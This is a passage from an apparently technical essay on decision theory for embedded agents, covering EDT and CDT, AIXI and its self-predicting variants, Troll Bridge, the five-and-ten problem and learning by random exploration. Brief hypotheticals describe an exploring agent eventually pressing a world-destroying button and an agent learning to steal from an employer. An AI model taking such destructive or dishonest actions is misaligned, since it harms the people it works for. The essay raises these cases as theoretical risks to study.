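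Armstrong treats the doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving to reach a total of 100 trillion people, and otherwise stops at 100 billion. You can choose one of two coupons. One pays you £1 if humanity survives, and the other pays you £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. If you want to maximise total welfare, the coupons are equally good. If you want to maximise average welfare, the coin coupon is worth about 500 times as much, because it may pay out when the population is small and £1 raises the average more. You would bet as if you expected doom, even though you think survival is as likely as heads. Similarly, if we set aside the effects on his descendants' welfare, an Adam who cared only about the average might stay in bed. He wouldn't expect a deer to come, but his going hungry would hardly lower the average among 2 billion people.

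This explains why people with the same evidence might bet differently, and it avoids both Adam's conclusion about the deer and the presumptuous philosopher's certainty. But it doesn't settle how confident Adam should be that a deer is coming, and people can want to know whether humanity will survive even if they don't plan to bet on it. Armstrong thinks the usual arguments for having a definite probability fail in such cases. That is plausible for Beauty, who can count either awakenings or coin tosses when she asks how often she is right, but less so for an agent who knows her birth rank and wants to know whether her plan will work.

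### What should the agent choose?

In the simplest version of the choice between 100 billion people and 100 trillion, the 99.9% prediction doesn't affect what she should do. Her act settles the total, so she compares the same two futures under EDT and CDT, and neither calculation includes the probability that she will perform either act. If she thinks the large future is better, she should choose it under both theories, even though she was almost certain she wouldn't. If she knew in advance that she prefers the large future and reliably acts on her preferences, she should not have started from even odds.

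The theories come apart once her choice might not work. Suppose that there is a 1% chance that her plan for the large future has a hidden fault, in which case only 100 billion people will ever live. Under SSA, the odds of a fault given that she tries the plan are

0.01 : 0.99/1,000 ≈ 10 : 1,

or about 91%. If she doesn't try it, the total is 100 billion anyway, and the chance of a fault stays at 1%. Trying is therefore strong evidence that trying is useless. If the attempt would cost half of what the large future would add, it is worth making only when the chance of a fault is below 50%, so under EDT she gives up.

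Under CDT, the answer depends on what she expects to do. Whether there is a fault is already settled, so she uses her overall probability of one, which is 1% if she is sure she won't try and 91% if she is sure she will. Trying looks worthwhile in the first case and wasteful in the second, so neither choice is ratifiable. An agent who deliberates as Joyce recommends ends up about 54% likely to try, as undecided as the traveller in Damascus. Under SIA, the chance of a fault is 1% whatever she does, so both EDT and CDT recommend trying.

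## How does an agent that predicts its own actions reason?

The problems so far specified the agent's probabilities, including her probability of fleeing to Aleppo or of trying a risky plan. An agent that acts many times has to learn such probabilities from its own history. Much of the mathematical work on how it could do this starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that has no beliefs about its own actions.

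### AIXI and the outside-agent assumption

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that some program can simulate, at least approximately. Each gets a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so an environment with a 10-bit description starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. If h is the history so far, the probability of percept e after action a is

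ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over environments ν and w(ν | h) is the current weight of each. After every percept, AIXI raises the weight of the environments that predicted it well. It plans through all the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

This formula takes the action as given and assigns it no probability, so taking the action changes none of the weights. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating her.

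The comparison suits a chess program, but not an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about. An embedded agent runs on hardware that its environment can damage or reprogram, whereas AIXI assumes that its policy will keep running whatever happens. Other agents may also have read the embedded agent's code or be running the same code, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. AIXI's list of environments includes only those that are computable in a weak sense. AIXI is not computable even in that sense, so it has no hypothesis that describes a world with a second AIXI in it, and nothing guarantees that its predictions of another AIXI would ever become accurate.

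### Three ways to value a policy

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a hidden state s that may influence both what the agent perceives and what it does, like the lesion in the smoking case. The agent's model gives a hidden state and a history the probability

P(s) × P(a₁ | s) × P(e₁ | s, a₁) × P(a₂ | s, a₁, e₁) × …

The factors for the actions are the agent's predictions of what it will do. As in ordinary EDT, the agent can condition on its actions only if these factors are all positive.

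With this model, there are three ways to calculate the probability of the next percept. The action-evidential formula conditions on the next action:

Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a).

The policy-evidential formula conditions on π, everything the agent plans to do for the rest of its life:

Σ P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π).

The causal formula intervenes on the action, which leaves the probability of the hidden state alone:

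Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a).

The history h includes the agent's past actions, so even a causal agent learns about the hidden state from what it has already done. It differs from an evidential agent only in that it doesn't treat what it is about to do as evidence. Intervening on the whole policy gives the same result as intervening on the next action, since interventions provide no evidence.

Everitt and colleagues show that the formulas can disagree with a story about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected. Seeing a doctor costs 4 and cures any infection, while an untreated infection costs 10. Agents who don't see the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1. Infected agents meet a kitten 20% of the time and, if they do, pet it 80% of the time. Healthy agents always meet one and pet it 20% of the time. A group of 1,000 agents who stay away from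 the doctor divides like this:

| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Meets no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Meets a kitten and pets it | 80 | 100 |
| Meets a kitten and leaves it alone | 20 | 400 |

An action-evidential agent would leave a kitten alone, because only 20 of the 420 agents who do so are infected, compared with 80 of the 180 who pet it. Before it has met one, it expects staying away from the doctor to be worth

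0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (20/420) × (−10) ≈ −4.3,

so it pays 4 to see the doctor. A causal agent would pet the kitten, since its chance of infection on meeting one is 100 in 600 whatever it does next. For this agent staying away is worth about −4.4, and it also sees the doctor. A policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on its plan to stay away and leave any kitten alone. It values this plan at about −3.5 and stays away. Everitt and colleagues explain that it treats the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy.

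The −3.5 depends on how the model treats agents who meet no kitten, however. They still have to make a second move, and the model assumes that half of them happen to make the one in the plan. Conditioning on the plan therefore keeps 200 of the 400 agents in the first row and all 420 who leave a kitten alone. Of these 620 agents, 220 (35%) are infected. If agents who meet no kitten had no second move to make, all 400 would fit the plan, and 420 of the 820 agents (51%) would be infected. Staying away would then be worth −5.1, and the agent would see the doctor after all.

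The informal explanation is about the disposition to leave a kitten alone. Only 20% of infected agents would leave a kitten alone if they met one, compared with 80% of healthy agents, so having this disposition would lower the chance of infection to 20%. But the policy-evidential formula conditions on the histories consistent with a policy, and an agent can have such a history without having the disposition.

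The formulas also disagree about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking and then taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 under the policy-evidential formula and $500,000 under the other two. But an agent who saw the million would want both boxes under all three formulas. Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still want to follow at every later step, so both kinds of evidential agent take one box without looking. An updateless agent would have no reason to avoid looking, since it would stick to its policy.

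A causal agent's actions can also depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and ordinary randomness in the environment. If the modeller moves all of it into the randomness, the evidential values stay the same, but the causal values become equal to the action-evidential ones. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for dividing the uncertainty. They also point out that their model doesn't capture the logical connection between two agents that run the same source code.

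### One mixture over actions and percepts

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, deal with this connection by giving the agent a single set of hypotheses about everything it will perceive and do. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and the agent's overall prediction ρ is an average over universes, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. It updates these weights when it acts,

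w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

and again when it sees the result,

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

AIXI makes only the second kind of update. The embedded agent evaluates an action using the weights it would have after taking that action, so it follows the action-evidential rule.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing this rule over the causal one. It allows new forms of cooperation, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. A causal decision theorist could accept both points and still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the first assumes that cooperating with a copy is a success and the second shows only that the rule is convenient.

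A prisoner's dilemma shows how an action changes the agent's beliefs about another player. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives probability β to the hypothesis that the other player has the same policy as itself. Otherwise, it thinks that the two policies come independently from the same pool, in which a policy has probability r of cooperating. Then

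P(other cooperates | I cooperate) = β + (1 − β)r,

P(other cooperates | I defect) = (1 − β)r.

Cooperating is worth 2β + 2(1 − β)r and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − β)r, so the agent cooperates if β is above one half, whatever r is.

In each universe, neither player's action affects what the other does in the same round. The agent's action is evidence about the other player's only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and so doesn't know exactly which policy it has. It has to discover its policy by watching what it does. If it already knew its policy, that knowledge would screen off its action from the other player's, as in the tickle defence.

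Meulemans and colleagues also show how two copies can come to recognise each other. The copies play repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. Suppose each starts out 10% confident that the other is a copy. Of the policies in the pool, 5% defect for as long as the other player does. Of the rest, half first cooperate in round one, a quarter in round two, and so on. Both copies begin by defecting. Each matching move is evidence that they are copies, so each player's confidence rises from 10% to 17%, 28%, 40% and then just over 50%, and they cooperate from the fifth round on.

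If they had started less than about 4.8% confident, β would never have passed one half and they would have defected forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting confidence because a universe with two identical agents is simpler, taking about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They prove that under a universal prior, which favours simple universes in this way, an agent's policy always carries some information about the rest of its world. But the proof doesn't show that the connection is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile in any particular game.

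### The grain of truth

An agent can learn reliably in this way only if it meets the grain-of-truth condition, which requires it to give some positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. More generally, it is enough if the agent never gives a history less than some fixed fraction of its true probability. If the condition holds, the agent's predictions of its percepts and of its own actions almost surely converge to the true probabilities. Its total expected prediction error is also limited, however long it runs. If the actual universe starts with a weight of 1/1,000, the limit is about 10 bits.

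The condition is hard to meet because what happens depends on the agent's policy, which depends on its hypotheses. If its designers add its current policy to the list of hypotheses, the agent's beliefs change. Its policy may then change too, and the new policy may not be on the list.

Wyeth and Hutter examine an agent that fails the condition. Their joint AIXI predicts its actions and percepts together, using a universal mixture like AIXI's. The agent is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include the process that produces its actions. They place it in an environment that simply repeats each action back to it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this pattern, and the total probability it gives to the correct percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture always gives them at least a fixed positive probability. In joint AIXI, a hypothesis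 also gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it is wrong about the environment.

This is a worst-case result, because the proof uses actions chosen to mislead the predictor. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. The failure comes partly from the mixture's probabilities, which can add up to less than one because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the predictor learn any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. It is not known whether this also works for random environments.

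One way to meet the condition is to use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if that program consults the same oracle. Researchers proved in 2015 that such oracles exist mathematically, and later showed that an ordinary computation can approximate one in the limit. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles solve the problems of joint AIXI. However, the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

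Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes that contain embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, which they call a reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about ρ itself, even though ρ is an average over programs that may rely on those answers. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever. However, all agents that use it must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

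### Equilibrium between similar agents

Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is the best response to the others' policies. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian learners who treat their own actions as outside inputs come close to playing a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, if their beliefs give nonzero probability to the policies the other players actually use. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

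Meulemans and colleagues define a different solution concept, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy must be the best one according to its own mixture, with its actions counted as evidence, and its predictions must match what happens. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once can satisfy both conditions. Suppose each player assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation, ε to mutual defection and zero to any other outcome. Each player expects a payoff of 2 given that it cooperates and 1 given that it defects, so it cooperates. Its prediction becomes exactly right as ε shrinks to zero.

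In the limit, the agent defects with probability zero, so Meulemans and colleagues carry over its earlier beliefs about what would happen if it defected. The players' cooperation depends on these beliefs, which neither player tests because neither defects. A player who thought the other would cooperate regardless would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting, and so would defect.

In an embedded equilibrium, a stricter concept, all the players share one account of how their policies are related and use it to work out what an unexpected action would indicate. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium for some such account. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can also be an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

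Meulemans and colleagues prove the following results:

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| An agent's predictions of its percepts and its own actions become accurate | Grain of truth |
| Play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium | Grain of truth; infinitely repeated game; players see all past actions and know their own payoffs; every history has positive probability; unlimited planning |
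| Play comes close to an embedded equilibrium | The same, and all players share one mixture |
| Agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead become nearly as good as unlimited planners | Grain of truth and further conditions, one of which fails for universal mixtures |
| Agents that plan further and further ahead become nearly as good as unlimited planners | Grain of truth; every history has positive probability; calculation errors shrink to zero |

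The equilibrium results are less informative outside such repeated games. If agents see only part of what happens and have to learn their rewards, every set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent may be convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous, so it never tries one and never discovers that it is wrong.

In this wider setting, agents can cooperate without treating their actions as evidence. An agent that treats its actions as outside inputs, as AIXI does, can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it starts with enough confidence that its own move *causes* the other player to make the same move. That belief would be false, but nothing the agent saw would contradict it. An agent's cooperation with its copy therefore isn't enough to show that it reasons evidentially.

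### Self-AIXI

An agent can also predict its own actions without treating them as evidence about anything else. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023 to avoid AIXI's exhaustive planning. With just two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, 20 steps produce about a trillion histories. AIXI has to find the best action at every point in this tree of histories, while Self-AIXI predicts its own actions instead.

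Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over policies. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that each policy is weighted by how well it has predicted the agent's actions. For each action, Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get from taking that action now and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people plan without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

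An agent that looks only one step ahead can eventually plan over a long range by learning to predict its own actions. Once it has learned that it always picks the best action by looking one step ahead, it predicts that it will choose its later actions the same way. Looking one step ahead with that prediction amounts to planning two steps ahead. Once it has learned to predict its two-step planning, it is in effect planning three steps ahead, and so on.

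Self-AIXI keeps its mixture over policies separate from its mixture over environments, however. Its actions change its beliefs about its own policy, but only its percepts change its beliefs about the environment. If it plays a single prisoner's dilemma against what may be a copy of itself, its choice to cooperate is evidence about its own policy but not about the other player's move. It therefore defects unless it believes that its move causes the other player's. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that on one definition of its value function, Self-AIXI is a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. Meulemans and colleagues also describe an embedded agent that looks one step ahead and relies on self-prediction for the rest. This agent uses a single mixture for both itself and its environment, so its choice to cooperate is evidence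 that a similar agent will cooperate.

Catt and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. They assumed that its policy mixture contains a grain of truth, but did not show how to construct such a mixture. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and Meulemans and colleagues have since done so with reflective oracles. The proof also assumed that an unusual action would not leave the agent much further from optimal behaviour than its normal actions do. Meulemans and colleagues show that their own version of this condition fails for universal mixtures.

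### Learning from random actions

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call the assumptions in Catt and colleagues' proof unjustified and show how to avoid them. They have Self-AIXI occasionally take a random action, so that it keeps collecting evidence about actions it would otherwise avoid. Given a grain of truth, they prove that this version eventually comes close to optimal behaviour, though the random actions prevent it from ever being fully optimal.

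A similar result holds for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts how much reward it will collect after each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random actions. Its future rewards depend on its future behaviour, so it also needs a grain of truth about itself. One random action in 1,000 is low enough for the proof to show that AIQI comes within 0.1 of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1, when each step counts for 90% as much as the one before.

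Random actions also change what agents learn about their copies. Kim and Lee show that interacting AIQI agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Two copies playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma will therefore mostly defect if they care very little about later rounds. A random action is effectively an intervention, because the agent's reasoning does not cause it. When one copy defects at random, the other does whatever it was going to do anyway, so the first learns that defecting doesn't make the other defect in that round. Meulemans and colleagues' agents don't test this with random actions, so they can go on believing that if they defected, their copies would too. An evidentialist can reply that the test is irrelevant, since a random defection is no evidence of what the copy does when the agent *decides* to defect.

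## Can an agent's knowledge of itself lead it to choose badly?

To judge an act under EDT, an agent supposes that it performs the act and asks what else would then be likely. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues, whose own actions are evidence about their environment, can do this as long as they give every action some probability. A program that knows its own code may be unable to, because it can work out what it is about to do. Standard Bayesian theory even requires it to, since the theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including the truth about what a given program outputs. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out, if the agent is sure that it will not take action A, then

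P(B | A) = 0/0,

so it has no expected utility for A to compare with its other options.

CDT avoids dividing by the action's probability, because an intervention sets the action regardless of how probable it was. But to evaluate an action it won't take, an agent that knows its own code must suppose that the code gives an output it cannot give, a problem FDT shares.

If an agent is slightly unsure what it will do, the ratio is defined but can still lead it to choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose that the left path is worth 5, and that the right path would be worth 10 to a working agent and −100 to a damaged one. The agent goes right only when it is damaged, so EDT values going right at −100 and the agent goes left. But working agents would get 10 by going right, and they never do so only because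 they reason this way. The tickle defence doesn't help. An agent that checks its circuits and finds them sound can rule out damage, but working agents never go right, so the probability of any outcome given that it goes right is 0/0 again.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of its small universe, which pays out whichever bill it takes. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent decides by looking for proofs:

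1. For a fixed time, search for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are each $0, $5 or $10.
2. If the search finds one in which x is more than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search runs for long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the $5 is never worth more than the $10.

One reason is that, in logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If the agent doesn't take the $10, then "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true, and so is any other sentence that begins the same way. Logicians call such sentences vacuously true.

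The other reason is Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. Under this theorem, if a system of logic can prove that a certain sentence is true provided it has a proof, then the system can prove the sentence itself. The system can therefore prove that having a proof guarantees truth only for sentences it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove this for every sentence.

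Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent's logic can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. Then the agent will find it, given enough time, and will take the $5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. It will get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It won't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
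6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.

The agent finds this proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, and everything it has proved is true. It can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. Together with S, this implies only that it won't take the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, since the agent needs time to find the proof.

An agent that tries short proofs first, and acts on whatever they show about the two bills, takes the $10 here because it is easy to prove what each bill pays. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a proof like the one above can also be short, and it doesn't get much longer if the universe becomes harder to predict. If the payout came from a complicated program that always gave the same results, the agent could find the misleading proof first. Being only 95% sure that it faces this problem doesn't help the agent much either, because it can make the same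 mistake when it reasons about that 95% case.

Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to have trouble choosing between banknotes. They use the problem to show that nobody has a full account of how an agent that is part of its world should work out what would happen if it chose differently. A person who knows she will take the $10 may also think something strange about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does her no harm, because the thought is about the worse option. The agent's strange thought is about the better option, so it takes the $5 and never gets the experience that would correct the thought. Unlike a rumour that a bank will fail, which can cause the failure, the agent's belief doesn't change what the $10 bill is worth.

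### Doing what one has proved one will not do

One repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can then never prove that it won't take an action, because the proof would make the conclusion false.

The chicken rule blocks the argument about the two bills. Suppose again that S has a proof. The agent can also prove that the $10 bill pays $10, so it can prove that it won't take the $10. Under the rule, it therefore takes the $10 and gets $10, which makes S false. It no longer follows that S is true if it has a proof, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

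A reader commenting on Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) notes that an agent with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop) does not need the rule. The reader concludes that this part of the trouble may come from approximating an ideal reasoner and not from the ideal itself, though any real agent has to approximate.

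The rule may cause harm even though a consistent agent never has to apply it. It adds a second reason for which the agent might act, and someone else can respond differently depending on which reason the agent acted on.

### Troll Bridge

The results in Demski's *Troll Bridge* are due to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0.

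In one version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. Inconsistent logic proves everything, including that crossing is safe. The agent wades unless it can prove that crossing is better. To prove that, it would have to prove that its own logic is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do so. So it wades. Demski accepts this decision but rejects the accompanying belief that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed. The agent proves this by another argument from Löb's theorem, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

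Several readers think the agent is right. One explains its reasoning roughly as follows. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own reasoning is consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Another reader observes that anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, so the agent is correct about what kind of agent it is. Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory go further and say it makes sense for the agent to think it controls whether arithmetic is consistent. A reader who disagrees replies that an onlooker should infer from the crossing that the bridge will blow up, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide what to do.

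These defences rely on the fact that an agent that needs proof can't take a calculated risk. Demski therefore gives a second version, in which the agent follows EDT and is certain of whatever it can prove. It has a chicken rule for probabilities: if it gives crossing a probability of zero, it crosses. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected utility, and it wades if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let L be the sentence "if I cross, the bridge blows up". The agent can reason as follows:

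1. Suppose that L has a proof.
2. Then I am certain of L, so for me crossing is worth −10 and wading is worth 0.
3. If I cross anyway, it isn't because crossing looked better, so it must be because of the chicken rule.
4. In that case, the troll blows up the bridge.
5. Therefore, if L has a proof, L is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, L has a proof.

The agent is now certain that crossing would end in an explosion, so it wades. The argument works just as well if an explosion reduces its utility by only 0.000001, so caution doesn't explain the choice. It also works however confident the agent was at the start that its logic is sound. If the agent had crossed because crossing looked like a good risk, the bridge would have held.

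Demski calls the case "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault makes an act more likely and separately causes harm, and the agent avoids the act because it would be a sign of the fault. But the smoker's evidence comes from what happened to other people, while this agent has never seen a bridge blow up. It expects harm only because it has worked out what crossing would mean if it had already concluded that it shouldn't cross. Demski has defended EDT against many similar objections and says that those defences don't work here.

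A chess example from the discussion below the post shows where Demski thinks the mistake lies. A player sees that sacrificing her queen would force checkmate in four moves. But she thinks that only bad players sacrifice their queens, and that a bad player would bungle the next four moves, so she keeps the queen. Demski eventually grants that this can be sensible if the player has independent reason to think that such sacrifices go with bad play. It makes no sense if the move looks bad only because she expects to play badly after it, and she expects to play badly only because the move looks bad. The evidentialist on the bridge seems to reason in this circular way, though the agent that needs proof arguably does not.

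The agent also cannot easily protect itself by thinking less. One reader suggests that it could notice where the argument is going and stop. Demski answers that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop thinking before its other beliefs were good.

### Random exploration

Another fix is to have the agent act at random now and then, as Kim and Lee's agents do. Every action then has some chance of being taken, and the agent estimates what actions are worth by trying them rather than by reasoning about itself. An agent that faced the two bills many times would sometimes pick up the $10 bill at random, find that it was worth $10, and start taking it deliberately.

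This works only if the agent cannot predict when it will act at random. If it could, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever the agent becomes too sure of its action, it should take a different one. This is a milder version of the chicken rule, with "almost certain" in place of "certain".

The result of a random act can also mislead an agent about the result of choosing that act deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard and is interviewed by someone who can read its code. Suppose the job is worth 10 and stealing from the employer adds 5. If the agent steals only on the rare days when it acts at random, the interviewer may still hire it, so its records show 15 for stealing and 10 for honesty. These records are accurate, but they cover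 only thefts by an agent that was normally honest. If the agent acts on them and steals whenever it can, the interviewer foresees this and rejects it, and it gets nothing.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the predictor can foresee the agent's reasoning but not its random acts. An agent that normally takes one box gets $1,001,000 whenever it takes both at random, but if it switches to taking both deliberately, it gets $1,000. As with Kim and Lee's copies, the agent learns from its random acts only the effect of taking the extra box, not what a deliberate choice would indicate about the prediction.

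Random action is also dangerous when some mistakes are permanent. Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, notes that an agent that keeps exploring would eventually press a button that destroys the world. If it acts at random once in 1,000 steps, and one in ten of those random actions presses the button, the chance that it does so within 10,000 steps is about 63%. Demski prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk, though such an agent may never test a mistaken fear.

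Exploration doesn't get the agent across the bridge either, if the troll counts randomness as a bad reason to cross. *Troll Bridge* describes an agent that explores and uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets probabilities for mathematical statements by running a market in which programs bet on them. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time. Once it finds the proof, it never chooses to cross again. A simple learning system that doesn't reason about proofs can do better. If it starts out expecting the bridge to hold, it crosses, collects 10 and keeps crossing.

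### Estimates that need not follow proofs

Demski thinks that making the agent's beliefs less responsive to proofs can work as a fix but is unprincipled, because the agent would then make better decisions by having worse beliefs. Demski also resists giving up EDT, arguing that a bookmaker can exploit any agent whose estimate of what an act *would* bring differs from its expectation conditional on the act. Eisenstat, who had presented Troll Bridge as an argument for a broad form of CDT, came to accept this argument.

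Demski proposes that the two estimates should agree in every situation that really arises, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. Suppose the agent estimates from experience that crossing is worth 10, and need not change that estimate if it proves L. Then step 3 of the argument fails, since the agent might cross because crossing looks better, and in that case the bridge holds. L therefore has no proof, and the two estimates never actually differ.

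Demski hasn't worked out how to produce such estimates, and a simple example shows why this is hard. Suppose the amounts in Newcomb's problem are $1 and $10 and the predictor is perfect. An agent that believes the contents are fixed takes one box, gets $10, and concludes that both would have paid $11. If it takes both, it gets $1 and concludes that one box would have paid nothing. Taking one box always pays $10 and taking both always pays $1, but the agent never sees anything that contradicts its beliefs, because they are wrong only about the option it didn't take.

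### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, drop the question of what the untaken option would have paid. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

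- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must have followed the hypothesis again and again, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

Let the $10 bill be worth 1 and the $5 bill 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always accurate, so the agent can reject it only a limited number of times. After that, the agent must estimate its reward as 1, and since it may not overestimate, it must actually earn 1 on average. It therefore takes the $10 nearly always. A hypothesis that recommends the $5 because of a proof can accurately predict a reward of only 0.5, and the proof gives it no extra weight.

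Oesterheld and colleagues also test the idea on a simpler problem related to the adversarial offer. A safe option pays 0.5. A risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe one, and otherwise pays nothing. An agent that knew all the logical facts would contradict itself. If it knew that it would choose the safe option, it would choose the risky one instead, because that would pay 1. If it knew that it would choose the risky option, it would prefer the safe one. Their agent learns to take the safe option, because the risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

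In this problem, an agent can do better by the usual standard for learning systems while earning less. The standard is to minimise regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned by always choosing the best single option. If the agent always plays safe, it earns 0.5 a round, but the risky option would have paid 1 each time, so its regret is 0.5 a round. If it takes the risky option every other round, it earns only 0.25 a round, but its regret falls to 0.25, the lowest it can reach without randomising. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the standard partly for this reason. They also reject any requirement that rational agents randomise.

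The proof that such agents can exist uses an auction among hypotheses before each decision. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays what it promised, and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each receives a small and shrinking allowance, so it can eventually bid again. Under one proposed schedule, the third hypothesis on the list receives 1/9 in the first round, 1/18 in the second, 1/27 in the third and so on. If that hypothesis recommends the risky option and spends all it has each time it wins, it can outbid an accurate bid of 0.5 at about rounds 50, 4,600 and 420,000, and the agent keeps testing the risky option indefinitely at ever longer intervals.

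These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues say the agents' choices generally agree with EDT. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round, whereas Kim and Lee's randomly exploring agents would mostly defect. But the theory guarantees only that each player does at least as well as it could be sure of doing with one fixed move, whatever the other player does, so the two may not cooperate.

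The one-boxing result depends on a predictor that foresees the agent's tests as well as its usual behaviour. A predictor with the agent's code could foresee both, because the auction involves no chance. A predictor that knew only the agent's habits would leave the opaque box empty if the agent usually took both boxes. The agent would then get nothing each time it tested one-boxing, and it would go on taking both boxes, misled in the same way as the security guard.

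The guarantees also hold only in the long run, so an agent that meets both conditions could still take the $5 in each of its first million decisions. The agent also has to test hypotheses by acting on them. If one kept predicting a high reward for pressing Demski's button, the agent would eventually have to press it.

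## What goes wrong when a model trained to predict is used to act?

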